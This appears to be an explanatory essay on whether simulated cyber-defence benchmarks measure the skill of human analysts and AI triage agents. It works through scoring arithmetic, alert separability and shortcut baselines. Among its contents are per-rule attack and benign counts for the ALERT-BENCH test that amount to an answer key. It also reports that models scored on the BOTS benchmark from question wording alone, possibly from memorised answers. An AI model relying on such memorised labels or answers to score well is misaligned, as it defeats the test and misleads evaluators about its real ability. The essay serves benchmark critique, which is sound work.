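# Do simulated cyber-defence benchmarks measure defender skill?

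## Alerts, triage and the networks in which defenders are tested

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for signs of intrusion and responds when it finds one. Much of its work starts from alerts, which are messages from detection tools that some activity matched a rule or looked abnormal. Most alerts have nothing to do with an attack, and someone has to work out which ones do. Researchers now test both human analysts and AI agents at this work in artificial networks where programs play the intruder and the office staff, but the meaning of the scores is disputed. If attack alerts in an artificial network look different from ordinary ones for reasons peculiar to that network, a defender can score well without the judgement needed to assess real alerts.

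### From a logged event to a decision

Suppose a machine inside a company requests several hundred pages from the company's web server, trying names such as "backup", "old" and "admin". Most of these pages do not exist, and for each missing page the server returns an error code in the 400s. The server logs the time of every request, the sender's address, the page and the code. The log is now longer than usual, but there is no alert yet.

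A small program on the server forwards the new lines to the SIEM (security information and event management system). *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) describes the SIEM as the central system in which a SOC collects log data and alerts from many sources. The SIEM puts the lines into a common format and compares them with its detection rules. Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, has one rule for a single web-server error of this kind and another for repeated errors from the same source. Both match, and the SIEM adds the alerts to the analyst's queue. Some rules combine events from several tools, so a failed login and an odd network connection on the same machine produce one alert instead of two.

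The next step is triage, the decision to close an alert or escalate it for further investigation. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a closed alert may get no further review, so wrongly closing one lets the attack continue, while wrongly escalating one takes up the time of more senior analysts. In the example, the analyst searches the SIEM for whatever else the sending machine has done. The analyst closes the alert if the machine is the scanner that the company's IT staff run every week to look for weaknesses, and escalates it if the machine is a receptionist's laptop.

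An alert is ambiguous when an attack and legitimate activity could both explain it. The log lines may be identical, so analysts need knowledge of the organisation to tell the two apart. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 21 practitioners from seven SOCs, one of whom said that recognising a false positive "comes down to knowing your environment". That knowledge is often missing. Another interviewee described a flood of unusual traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool. Nobody had told the SOC about the tool, and the networking team at the next desk didn't know about it either.

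An alert set off by the company's own scanner is a benign trigger, because the rule matched what it was written to match but the activity is legitimate in that organisation. One of the interviewees said such activity "just manifests in the same way as particular malware would". In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues found that 49% of the alerts they examined at a supercomputing centre were benign triggers.

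A false alarm is an alert raised when no security-related event took place. One interviewee told Alahmadi and colleagues about a shop that sold a piece of furniture called something like a "drop table". Those words are also a database command that deletes data, so every sale set off an alert for SQL injection, an attack in which an intruder slips database commands into a web form. The interviewee gave this as an example of a badly written signature that took no account of benign conditions. The border between the two categories is not sharp, but for triage the useful difference is what an analyst needs to close the alert. An analyst can close the furniture alert by reading the message itself, whereas closing the scan alert requires a fact that the alert does not contain.

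Yang and colleagues also separate successful attacks from failed attempts. A failed attempt still comes from an attacker, so an alert about it is an attack alert when classified by cause, even though a busy SOC may have good reason to ignore it.

### Three kinds of test

The most abstract tests are decision games. *Automated Cyber Defence* (Vyas, Hannay and colleagues, 2023) describes such a simulated network as a finite state machine in code, meaning a set of possible states with rules for moving between them. No real computer is attacked, and "compromised" is a value the program stores for a machine. The best-known examples are the CAGE challenges, public competitions from TTCP, a defence-research partnership of five English-speaking countries. In TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, a defender protecting one zone receives 92 numbers each time it chooses an action. Only 32 of them are alerts, with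 one yes-or-no flag for a malicious process and one for a malicious connection on each of up to 16 machines. The rest give the mission phase, the state of the firewalls and short messages from other defenders. The defender can examine a machine, delete malicious processes, restore the machine to a clean state, set up a decoy service, or block and reopen traffic between zones.

The defender's score starts at zero and can only fall. The defender loses points when a simulated user cannot work or reaches a compromised service, and when the attacker disrupts a machine. Penalties reach 10 points in zones the current mission depends on. Restoring a machine takes five turns, during which its user cannot work, so a defender that restores everything on suspicion loses points. Such games need a do-nothing baseline, the score of a defender that takes no action at all. *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and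 colleagues, 2022) reports a baseline of −3,112 points for the second CAGE challenge, where the best possible score is 0.

This kind of test generates benign alerts at random. In *CAGE Challenge 4*, each action of a simulated user has a 1% chance of raising a flag, compared with 75% for an attacker's fast scan and 25% for a slow, careful one. (The second challenge's description also included simulated users, but according to *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024), its official evaluation left them out.) A flag is just a "1", whether a user or an attacker raised it, so the defender can only go by where and how often flags appear, or spend two turns on a closer look. The game involves uncertainty, but the defender never has to read an alert and judge whether the explanation is plausible.

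A cyber range is a network of real or virtual machines for exercises and experiments. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, used one that the Swedish Defence Research Agency maintains. Their network had 37 virtual machines, most running Windows. Wazuh collected events using its default rules and 586 more rules from a public collection. An automated program attacked the network for two hours at a time. The defender could respond only by switching a machine off or by blocking its traffic to and from other parts of the network.

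Five people with experience of log analysis also took the test, defending the same network as the software agents. The people worked from Wazuh's dashboard. The agents had a much narrower view, because a translation program checked for new events every 30 seconds and passed on only those that fitted one of 11 predefined attack steps.

The score is a running cost. An outside party rated each machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the cost of one time step is

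cost = Σ (confidentiality + integrity, for each machine under the attacker's control) + Σ (availability, for each machine the defender has switched off).

The defender loses points equal to a machine's availability rating for each step the machine is off, and half that for each step its traffic is blocked. For a file server rated 4, that is 4 points per step while it is off and 2 while it is cut off from the other subnets. A defender that does nothing loses points only for machines that are off. The defender never has to say whether a given alert came from an attack. Triage affects the score only through its consequences, and the score also depends on the choice of response and the ratings assigned to each machine.

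Here the benign alerts come from software that really runs. Scripted users exchange emails, open files and visit internal web pages on a schedule, and a simulated administrator occasionally runs commands on other people's machines with remote-access tools that intruders also use. Nyberg and colleagues measured the effect of these users in sessions without an attacker. The chance of a false alert for a given attack step in a given time step averaged 1.7% without the simulated users and 3.3% with them, so about half of the false alerts came from the machines' own background activity. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) describes a smaller range of eight machines and states which parts are real. The services, the exploit code and the loss of user traffic when the defender isolates a machine are real, but the users and attackers are scripts.

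The third approach replays recorded logs instead of running a live network. Tsegai and colleagues fed four days of recorded activity, including a multi-stage attack, into Wazuh and sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts, of which 225 were attack alerts and 1,022 were benign. The defender, in their study a language model with search tools, gets one alert at a time. It can look up related alerts by rule, machine and time, follow an address or user name through the logs, count events, look for rare combinations, and check which machine is which. It then dismisses or escalates the alert. Its actions can't affect the network, because the activity has already been recorded, and its score depends directly on its decision about each alert. Of the three designs, this one is closest to the triage a first-line analyst does.

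The recorded logs, however, come from a cybersecurity testbed, not from an enterprise network. They belong to a family of public datasets that Uetz and colleagues also use. Routine activity on the testbed produced the benign alerts, nearly all of which report a successful login to a mail server, the opening of an encrypted connection or a generic event from an intrusion-detection tool. By convention, an alert counts as an attack alert if it matches an event in the list of attack steps, and as benign otherwise.

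*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) uses replayed logs for a different task, in which an AI agent queries them to answer questions about an attack. The logs fill 57 tables and come from a fictional ski company, with eight simulated attacks against a background of randomly simulated benign events. A correct answer earns 1 point. A wrong answer still earns 0.4 if it contains the last intermediate finding on the way to the correct one, 0.16 for the finding before that, and so on. Each question starts from an alert that belongs to an attack, so the agent has to investigate the attack but never has to decide whether an alert signals one.

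### How the scores work

When a test asks for a decision on each alert, four counts describe the result. Take a defender who has worked through 200 alerts, of which 20 came from an attack:

| | Escalated | Closed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Benign alerts | 18 | 162 | 180 |
| Total | 34 | 166 | 200 |

Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of alerts that come from attacks: 20/200, or 10%. Recall is the share of attack alerts that the defender escalated, 16/20 = 0.80. Precision is the share of escalated alerts that were attacks, 16/34 = 0.47. The false-positive rate is the share of benign alerts that the defender escalated, 18/180 = 0.10. F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is high only when both are:

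F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.59.

Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, is 178/200, or 89%. A defender who closed every alert without reading any of them would reach 90%, so few people report accuracy alone.

SOC staff use "false positive" in another sense, to describe the alarms in the queue rather than anybody's decisions about them. When an analyst interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues said that 99% of alarms were false positives, this meant, in the terms above, a prevalence of about 1%.

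Recall and the false-positive rate each concern one kind of alert, so they stay put when the mixture changes, provided the alerts themselves are no harder or easier. Precision does not. With recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and prevalence *p*,

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When half the alerts in a test are attacks, the same defender's precision rises to 0.89 and its F1 to 0.84. Yang and colleagues found that 0.01% of alerts at the supercomputing centre had to do with successful attacks. At that prevalence, 10 of 100,000 alerts are attacks, and the defender flags 8 of them along with 9,999 benign alerts. Its ability is unchanged, but its precision falls below 0.001 and its F1 to 0.0016.

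Researchers who construct a test choose its prevalence, the share of alerts that are true. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) uses one set of 50 true and 50 false alerts and another of 5 true and 30 false. Tsegai and colleagues' sample has a prevalence of 18%. F1 depends on prevalence, so scores from such tests are not comparable with each other, let alone with a figure from a working SOC.

A defender can also raise recall by escalating alerts more readily, but this produces more false positives. Signal detection theory has measures that separate this readiness to escalate from the ability to tell malicious alerts from benign ones. Some tests give one kind of error more weight than the other in the score. *SIR-Bench* (2026) combines the share of attacks detected with the share of benign alerts dismissed and gives detection more weight, on the grounds that a missed attacker keeps access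 to the network while a false alarm only wastes an analyst's time.

### What a score can support

This arithmetic does not show whether the alerts were a fair test of judgement. That is a question of construct validity, which is whether a test score reflects the ability it is meant to measure. A driving test in an empty car park can be strict, repeatable and correctly marked, and still not show the examiner how the candidate handles traffic.

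People use a defender's score to support at least three different claims, each of which needs different evidence. The weakest claim is that defender A beats defender B on this test. Supporting it requires testing both under identical conditions, with enough repetitions to rule out luck. Wolk and colleagues could make this claim about the second CAGE challenge. Over 1,000 games in each setting, their best defender, which took a vote among many trained models, scored −57 in total, while a single well-tuned model scored −73.

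Saying that A is skilled is a larger claim, because it is about A and not only about the test. It requires construct validity, which means that the points must come from the ability in question and not from some regularity of the test environment. The original score partly measured familiarity with the training conditions. When Wolk and colleagues tested the defenders on networks they had not met in training, every one of them did worse. The defenders also did worse overall against an unfamiliar attacker, although it was less efficient than the ones they had trained against.

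The claim that A will perform well in a real SOC is the one buyers and employers care about, and skill alone does not guarantee it. A skilled defender may still fail where attacks are a thousand times rarer than in the test, or where nobody will share the network diagrams. In principle, A could also perform well without skill if the SOC's attack alerts happened to have the same giveaways as those in the test. The claim therefore needs its own evidence, either from work on a SOC's actual alerts or from a detailed comparison of the test with the SOC where the defender will work.

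## The case that simulated tests overstate defender skill

In the earlier example, a machine requested hundreds of missing pages from a company's web server, and the analyst had to find out whether it was the company's own scanner or a receptionist's laptop. If the company had no scanner, its staff never followed broken links, and only the attacker's machine requested missing pages, the alert would look the same. But an analyst could then escalate every alert of this kind without investigating and always be right.

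The case against simulated tests is that most of their alerts don't require judgement. An alert calls for judgement only if either an attack or legitimate activity could have set it off. The people who build a test network write one set of scripts for the attacker and another for the staff. Unless they deliberately make the two do similar things, the alerts will differ in ways that have little to do with malice, and a defender can score most of the points by sorting alerts on those differences. In a working SOC, administrators run scanners and staff do odd things, so the differences are smaller and a defender who relied on them does worse. If this argument is right, the test score overstates skill, and the score alone doesn't show by how much.

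Part of this argument is about real alerts, and testing it requires measurements from working SOCs. But anyone can already check the claim that simulated alerts are easy to tell apart, because some researchers publish enough detail about their test alerts for the necessary calculations.

### Separability and the lowest achievable error

Take everything the defender can see about an alert, such as the rule, the address, the time and the text, and call it *x*. Attack alerts have one distribution over the possible values of *x* and benign alerts have another. The overlap between the two is

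overlap = Σ min( P(*x* | attack), P(*x* | benign) ),

where the sum runs over all values of *x*. The overlap is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when no value of *x* occurs in both. Separability is 1 minus the overlap.

As an example, take 100 attack alerts and 100 benign ones, and a defender who sees only which of two rules matched:

| | Attack alerts | Benign alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Web-server error | 80 | 30 |
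| Login | 20 | 70 |

The overlap is 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50. The best policy is to escalate every web-server error and close every login, which gets 30 benign alerts and 20 attack alerts wrong, or 50 out of 200. That 25% is the lowest achievable error, which statisticians call the Bayes error. No defender, however clever, can expect to get below it without more information. With prevalence *p*, the general formula is

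lowest error = Σ min( *p* · P(*x* | attack), (1 − *p*) · P(*x* | benign) ).

If scripts that never request a missing page replace the staff, all 100 benign alerts are logins. The overlap drops to 0.20, and the lowest error falls to 20 out of 200, or 10%. A defender with the same policy as before makes less than half as many mistakes.

Where attacks are rare, closing every alert as benign produces few errors, so a low error rate alone does not show that attacks can be separated from benign activity. The overlap avoids this problem because it does not depend on how common attacks are.

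Defenders investigate because more information can lower the lowest achievable error and never raises it. Looking up the sending machine, for example, splits "web-server error" into errors from the company's scanner and errors from everything else, and the overlap within each group may be much smaller. But if the rule name alone already brings the error close to zero, a search can add almost nothing, and a defender who investigates well gets the same score as one who doesn't investigate.

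### How a simulated network loses its overlap

The Austrian Institute of Technology (AIT) has published one of the best-documented simulations. Its alert dataset was the only public one Uetz and colleagues could find that met their requirements. *Maintainable Log Datasets for Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Landauer, Skopik and colleagues, 2022) describes the underlying recordings, which cover eight versions of a small company's network. Each version ran for four to six days and included the same multi-stage attack in a slightly different form.

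The simulated staff in these networks are state machines. They switch between states such as "logged in", "viewing files" and "idle" with set probabilities, and click on links through an automated browser. They sometimes fail to log in, take breaks, and keep different hours. But a program that follows existing links seldom requests a missing page, and none of the user scripts in the 2022 paper scans for vulnerabilities.

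Landauer and colleagues warn that overly simple simulated users produce unrealistically few false positives, because real people are erratic and sometimes put systems into states that a detection tool mistakes for an attack. They also say they cannot guarantee representative false-positive rates on their own data. They compared their simulated users with real ones, the members of eight four-person teams in a one-day security exercise, and the match was close. Real users averaged 306.2 look-ups of the company's servers a day and simulated users 307.2. But this comparison measured how often users accessed the mail server or file share. The overlap between normal activity and attacks depends on how often users do something that looks like an attack, and simulated users can still differ from real ones in that.

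In a follow-up study, *Introducing a New Alert Data Set for Multi-Step Attack Analysis*, Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger (2023) collected alerts from three detection tools for the eight recordings. To measure how specific each type of alert was to the attack, they compared its rate during a phase of the attack with its rate over five hours of normal operation about a day earlier. Their robustness score is 1 minus the ratio of the normal rate to the attack rate (with a floor of zero), averaged over the networks. In one network, a processor-load detector raised one alert in 18,000 seconds of normal operation and one in the 2,120 seconds when the attacker was cracking passwords, so its score there was 1 − 2,120/18,000 = 0.88.

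Nineteen types of alert scored 1.0 for robustness and also appeared in every network where the relevant attack phase took place. They included Wazuh's alerts for sudo, the command that lets a Linux user run something with administrator rights. Sudo use revealed the attacker in the simulation, but real administrators use the command routinely.

The attacker's tools also make the alerts easier to separate. This attacker uses Nmap, dirb and WPScan, which are standard programs for finding machines, hidden files and weak WordPress plug-ins, and does not try to use them quietly. Nmap puts its own name in its web requests, and one of the detection rules matches that name. In the sample output that comes with AIT's *alert data set*, the directory scan in one network accounts for a group of 410,333 alerts, about 87% of the 473,104 that AIT reports for that network. The upload of a backdoor, a far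 more serious event, accounts for two alerts in the same output.

A small network also produces few kinds of innocent event. AIT's network has a mail server, a file share, a cloud store, an internal WordPress site and a gateway for remote staff, and most of its benign alerts come from events such as logins and software updates. Landauer and colleagues note that calling these alerts "false positives" is misleading, since the rules worked as intended. The alerts are therefore benign triggers, but no analyst would puzzle over a successful mail login, so a test can contain many benign triggers but hardly any ambiguous alerts.

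Times and addresses can also reveal which activity is the attack. In the network called russellmitchell, the main attack ran from about three until a quarter to five in the morning, and no simulated employee starts work before five. In two other networks, a rule that flags web addresses ending in ".biz" as suspicious caught the data theft, but only because the set-up had drawn a ".biz" domain for the attacker. In a third network, the company had a ".biz" address, and the same rule raised alerts about the company's own traffic.

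All of this is avoidable. In the cyber range that Nyberg and colleagues used, simulated users and background services triggered Wazuh alerts, as the attacker did. But AIT's data are not an isolated case either. *Benchmarking the Benchmark* (2021) compared nine statistical features of network traffic and found that two real-world datasets, despite their different origins, resembled each other more than they resembled the synthetic ones. That study looked at raw traffic rather than alerts, so it supports the suspicion but doesn't measure the overlap between benign and malicious alerts. To deal with this problem before an experiment on an artificial dataset, *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) removed every alert type that only malicious traffic had triggered.

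*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) includes a trial in which a triage agent achieved perfect precision, recall and F1 on six synthetic alerts. Each alert was of a different type, such as an SSH password attack, a port scan or a known malicious file, so its name alone was enough to determine the right answer. The rule-based system used for comparison had a recall of 0.75. With only six alerts, it must have caught three of four attacks, so the agent's entire advantage was one alert.

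### A rule lookup on ALERT-BENCH

Tsegai and colleagues built their triage test, which they call ALERT-BENCH, from the russellmitchell recordings, with ten simulated users. They chose this network because it had the fewest alerts, which kept repeated runs affordable, and they made the choice without reference to any agent's results. Their paper breaks the 1,247 alerts down by detection rule:

| Rule | What it reports | Attack alerts | Benign alerts |
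|---|---|---|---|
| 9701 | Successful mail login | 0 | 433 |
| 20101 | Generic intrusion-detection event | 0 | 275 |
| 86601 | Opening of an encrypted connection | 3 | 273 |
| 31101 | Web-server error in the 400s | 187 | 0 |
| 31151 | Repeated errors from the same source | 33 | 0 |
| 52507 | Antivirus database update | 0 | 25 |
| 14 others | | 2 | 16 |
| Total | | 225 | 1,022 |

Suppose a defender looks only at the rule number, escalates alerts from rules 31101 and 31151, and closes the rest. This catches 187 + 33 = 220 of the 225 attack alerts and escalates no benign ones. Precision is 1, recall is 220/225 = 0.978, and

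F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.978 / (1 + 0.978) = 0.989.

Tsegai and colleagues did not run this lookup. Its figures come from adding up the rows of their table, and the two rules were chosen from the same totals, with the answers already known. The lookup therefore can't be fairly compared with an agent that has to work without the answers. It is a shortcut baseline that measures only how much of the answer can be inferred from the rule number.

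The same table gives the lowest achievable error for a defender who sees only the rule. For rule 86601, the best policy is to close every alert, which misses three attacks. The table groups the last 14 rules together, so the minimum there could be anywhere from zero to two errors. The total is between 3 and 5 errors in 1,247 alerts, or at most 0.4%. By rule, the two distributions overlap by between 1.3% and 2.2%.

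Tsegai and colleagues compared five common ways of organising a language model's investigation, using the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the same search tools for each. The simplest, Direct-Prompt, reads the alert, makes up to three searches and decides. ReAct chooses each search based on the last result. A third design runs ReAct three times and takes a majority vote. Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification investigate, reach a decision and then review it, Self-Refine by criticising its own work and Chain-of-Verification by writing and answering checking questions. Direct-Prompt did best, with an F1 of 0.744, and Chain-of-Verification did worst, with 0.371.

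They then designed an agent, AIDA, which divides the work among several roles. A Strategist decides what to look for, a search component runs the queries, and the Strategist proposes a verdict. An Adversary, which sees the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning, challenges the verdict. A Judge then decides or asks for another round, and needs stronger grounds to close an alert than to escalate it. AIDA reached an F1 of 0.958 with an average of 4.3 searches per alert. It made 19 errors, missing 7 attack alerts and escalating 12 benign ones, compared with 5 errors for the lookup, which runs no searches.

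One of AIDA's successes shows that the score can't always distinguish careful triage from closing alerts unread. A user had logged in to the mail server seven times in three minutes from one internal address. The Strategist's output classified this as an automated attack on a valid account, with 95% confidence. The Adversary's counterargument was that there had been no failed logins and no outside address, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly closed the alert. Triage calls for this kind of weighing of evidence, but the alert came from rule 9701, and all 433 of that rule's alerts in the sample are benign. A defender who closes all of them unread earns exactly the same credit.

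Data from the other AIT networks suggest that the pattern is not a quirk of one sample. Rules 31101 and 31151 both have robustness scores of 1.0 across the eight networks. The scores are rounded, though, and a directory scan can raise so many alerts that a handful of innocent ones would disappear in the rounding, so simulated users may still have caused a few web-server errors. Landauer and colleagues also tried filtering alerts by detector name alone, keeping only the 26 detectors that had done best across the eight networks. In russellmitchell, this cut 45,544 alerts, including those from a third detection tool that ALERT-BENCH leaves out, to 11,705. The filter kept 11,230 of the 12,015 alerts that fell within the attack phases. Treated as a triage decision, it has a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.93, although any alert raised during an attack phase counts as an attack alert here,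 whatever caused it.

Landauer and colleagues present the result as evidence that their method picks out the useful detectors, but they add that the method needs labels, which a working SOC generally doesn't have. Even the name of the product that raised an alert helps predict whether the alert comes from the attack. In the version of the data that Uetz and colleagues use, 7,661 of 23,116 Wazuh alerts (33%) come from the attack, compared with only 44 of 9,186 alerts (about 0.5%) from Suricata, a tool that watches network traffic.

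### How many of the attack alerts are ambiguous?

Tsegai and colleagues tested whether all five common designs had missed the same 26 attacks because the alerts for those attacks were indistinguishable from benign ones. For each of the 225 attack alerts, they masked the timestamp and process number in the log line, then searched the whole recording for an otherwise identical line labelled benign. They found a match for only 3 alerts, two of which were among the 26 missed, so this kind of ambiguity was not the reason.

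The test is strict, though, because two log lines pass only if everything else in them is the same, including the addresses, the user name and the requested page. A scan from the IT department's scanner and a scan from the receptionist's laptop would fail it because the two machines have different addresses. The case is still hard, because an analyst who doesn't know which machine is which learns nothing from the addresses. The count of three is therefore a minimum.

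A much looser standard would require only that some benign alert in the sample came from the same rule as the attack alert. According to the table above, at most five attack alerts meet even this standard. By either standard, the sample contains almost no attack alerts that a defender has to tell apart from similar benign ones.

The alerts can still look ambiguous to someone who hasn't seen the table. A single web-server error, for example, fits a mistyped address as well as it fits a scan. But the benchmark contains no web-server errors with innocent causes, so a defender who escalates every one on sight is never penalised, and a defender who first rules out a mistyped address gains no advantage. The same alert can therefore be ambiguous, because it could have either cause in the real world, and perfectly separable, because the test includes only the malicious one.

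### Why most agents did badly anyway

The best objection to this argument is that five of the six agent designs missed at least 40% of the attacks, which should not have happened if the alerts were so easy to separate. The argument needs correcting to account for this.

The agents didn't have the table. Nobody told them that a web-server error in this network always means an attack, and they got no feedback from which to learn it. A defender that trains on labelled examples, or plays the same simulation thousands of times for points, can discover such a shortcut without anyone intending it. A language model without that training has only its general knowledge of security, which suggests that a missing page is usually harmless. A defender can therefore score poorly even when high separability makes a high score easy to achieve.

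A low score may also have causes other than ambiguity. Tsegai and colleagues traced many of the failures to empty searches. Across all five designs, 211 of the 602 wrongly closed attack alerts followed an investigation that had retrieved nothing. ReAct closed 98.6% of the attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% when at least one did. For Direct-Prompt the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. An empty result shows only that one query found nothing, perhaps because the query was bad, but the agents tended to treat it as evidence that the alert was harmless. On benign alerts, where closing is the right answer, an empty search changed the rate of closing by at most 2.8 percentage points. These are associations, and some alerts may be both hard to search on and hard to recognise.

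Having the model review its own decisions made them worse. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong, which lowered its F1 from 0.669 to 0.371. The five designs also failed on different alerts. Only 32 of the 225 attacks were caught by all five, but 199 were caught by at least one. If the alerts had been impossible to decide, the designs should have failed on more of the same ones.

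The choice of model matters at least as much. These experiments used an April 2025 version of GPT-4.1, although the paper appeared in October 2026. On a different set of 100 alerts, *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* reports 98% accuracy for the newer GPT-5 and 75% for the small GPT-4o-mini. Tsegai and colleagues also ran AIDA with five freely available models on 300 of their alerts, and F1 ranged from 0.098 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.952 for Qwen3.5 9B, two models of about the same size. The alerts and their overlap were the same for all five models. A current model could well score far higher on ALERT-BENCH than the five designs did without being any better at ambiguous alerts.

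The argument does hold for the high scores. AIDA's result is compatible with good judgement, but also with the simpler explanation that its instructions suit the benchmark. Its Strategist is told that for scans the alert's own content is often the only signal, and that traces of an attacker's tool in that content are enough to escalate. This is sensible advice, but 220 of the benchmark's 225 attack alerts come from two noisy web scans. Tsegai and colleagues settled the instructions after trying them on 170 other alerts from the same network. This is normal practice and kept the test alerts unseen, but any regularity of the network was also present in those 170.

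The Strategist alone scored 0.917 on the 300-alert subset, against 0.952 for the full system with the Adversary and Judge, a difference that could be due to chance. So most of AIDA's lead over the common designs seems to come from the Strategist's set-up, perhaps its instructions or its clear record of which searches had come back empty. The experiments varied the roles but not the wording, so they don't show which.

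AIDA's result on a second AIT network, which had a broader attack and a prevalence of 6%, is some evidence that AIDA had not merely adapted to the first. It scored 0.927 on 337 alerts and missed one of 20 attacks, a request from a directory scan. The Strategist searched for the requested page, which occurs only once in the scan, so it found only the alert it had started from. The Adversary and the Judge accepted the result.

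However, both networks come from the same simulation, and AIDA did worse on the harder alerts. In the main test, it caught one of the five attack alerts that didn't come from the two web scans. It closed all three attack alerts that were identical to a benign alert. These are too few alerts to show whether AIDA's judgement is good or bad, and an F1 of 0.958 over the whole sample doesn't make up for that.

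## The case that simulated tests are sound for limited claims

People who build simulated tests can accept much of this criticism and still defend a smaller claim, that a test shows which of two defenders is better or whether a change improved one of them. They can also argue that it does so more cheaply than a trial on a company's live alerts. Neither claim requires a defender who gets 96% in a test network to get 96% in a working SOC. Deason, Bali and colleagues (2025) take this position in *CyberSOCEval* about their own tests, which come from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike. They warn readers not to treat a score as a forecast of performance in production, but say it can give "a relative signal" about how well two systems reason.

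### What researchers gain from control

Calculating a defender's recall requires the total number of attack alerts. Nobody knows that number in a working SOC, because some attacks go unnoticed. Researchers running a simulation have a list of the attack's steps because they launched it themselves.

Designers of simulated tests can also publish everything, because the data exposes no real people or company. Real logs contain employees' names and messages and show fairly well where the company is vulnerable. Publication lets outsiders find mistakes. For example, a group at Microsoft reported a bug in the code of one of the CyberSOCEval tests, and Deason and colleagues corrected their results in October 2025.

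Simulated tests are also easier to repeat. *NetForge RL* (Jankowski, 2026) describes a decision game in which three defenders guard separate zones of a network and read synthetic Windows logs. All the randomness in a game, including the timestamps, comes from one starting number, the seed. The same seed and the same actions reproduce every log and point exactly, so defenders tested on the same seed can't score higher by getting an easier game. The final test uses network layouts from seeds that never occur in training.

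The same control lets a researcher change one thing at a time. NetForge has six small tests for this purpose. One hides a single true alert among false ones of equal severity, and another delays the logs. A simple scripted defender that copes with clear signals scored 0.50 out of 1 with the false alerts and 0.79 with the delayed logs. These separate scores show where the defender is weak, which a total score wouldn't.

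Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, needs a great many games. The full version of NetForge runs about 144 steps a second on a laptop processor. A stripped-down version reaches 250,000 steps a second by playing 4,096 games at once, but it replaces the logs with a single alert number for each machine. Jankowski says that agents trained on the fast version do not transfer to the full one, so researchers can use the fast version to debug their training methods but not to produce a defender that can read logs.

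### When a ranking survives inflated scores

Suppose a defender's score is the sum of two parts, the score it would get without shortcuts and a bonus from shortcuts:

score = skill + bonus.

A then outscores B whenever

skill of A − skill of B > bonus of B − bonus of A.

If A and B get the same bonus, the right-hand side is zero and the ranking is correct however inflated the scores are. The ranking is also correct if the bonuses differ by less than the skills do. The sceptics' argument doesn't refute this part of the defence, because showing that a test is too easy doesn't show that it is easier for A than for B.

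But bonuses will differ if the defenders are good at different things. Imagine that A recognises obvious attacks almost perfectly and guesses when an alert is ambiguous. B investigates everything, handles ambiguous alerts well, and now and then finds a reason to doubt an obvious case. In the test, 90% of alerts are easy to separate and 10% are ambiguous. In the SOC that wants to hire one of them, the split is half and half. The table gives the share of correct decisions:

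| | Separable alerts | Ambiguous alerts | Test | SOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 50% | 93.2% | 74.0% |
| B | 92% | 80% | 90.8% | 86.0% |

A beats B by 2.4 points on the test but would do worse than B by 12 points in the job. A's lead is 0.06(1 − *q*) − 0.30*q*, where *q* is the share of alerts that are ambiguous. The lead reaches zero at *q* = 1/6, so the ranking reverses once more than one alert in six is ambiguous. If B had been better on both kinds of alert, no mixture could have reversed the order. A test that reports scores for the two kinds separately therefore supports a ranking much better than one that reports only the total.

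Something similar may have happened on a public benchmark. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on the first edition of Boss of the SOC (BOTS), a competition from the software company Splunk. The models searched recorded logs to answer 31 questions about a defaced website and a ransomware infection at a fictional company. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with 93.9% of the points, ahead of GPT-5.6 Terra with 92.1%.

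Kassianik and colleagues then took away the logs and every other tool. The models still earned a large but very uneven share of the points from the wording of the questions alone. GPT-5.5 earned 54.9%, Opus 4.8 earned 50.0%, Terra 18.4% and GPT-5.6 Luna 13.1%. The competition is old and its answers are public, so some models may have learned them in training, but the experiment can't establish that this explains the scores.

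In the main test, the agents also received the answers to earlier questions where a later one depended on them. With that help but without the logs, Opus 4.8 earned 74.8% and Terra 39.3%. If both would have earned those points anyway, Opus 4.8 gained 19.1 of the remaining 25.2 points by investigating (76%) and Terra gained 52.8 of 60.7 (87%), which reverses their order. This rough calculation doesn't prove that Terra investigates better, because the questions left over for Opus 4.8 may have been harder. But Opus 4.8's lead of 1.8 points in the main test is weak evidence that it investigates better, since it may have earned about 35 more points than Terra without investigating.

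Rankings can also change while the test stays the same. With basic instructions, Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 0.26 on ExCyTIn-Bench, o3-mini 0.219 and GPT-4o-mini 0.165. When they added notes on using the alert tables as a guide, GPT-4o-mini led with 0.290, followed by GPT-4o with 0.273 and o3-mini with 0.259. A model that a company runs on its own servers may also behave differently from one set of runs to the next, even though the simulated network repeats exactly. On BOTS, GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 91.4% to 78.8% between two sets of runs. OpenAI had changed the verification status of the researchers' account in between, but Kassianik and colleagues don't attribute the fall to that because other things may have changed too.

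Large gaps in score are safer to rely on than small ones. In Wu and colleagues' comparison of methods, no change of method moved a model's score by more than 0.15 in a single attempt, and the gap between GPT-4o and the best model they tested is about 0.31. Experiments that added simulated users to a test network also give some support to the case for simulated tests, because the ranking of the defenders stayed the same. I would therefore accept wide leads as evidence of a difference in whatever the test measures, but require further evidence for narrow ones.

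### Low scores and where they come from

Current models do badly on some simulated tests, so simulation does not make every task easy. But as with ALERT-BENCH, a low score may have causes other than ambiguity, such as too much to read or poor database queries.

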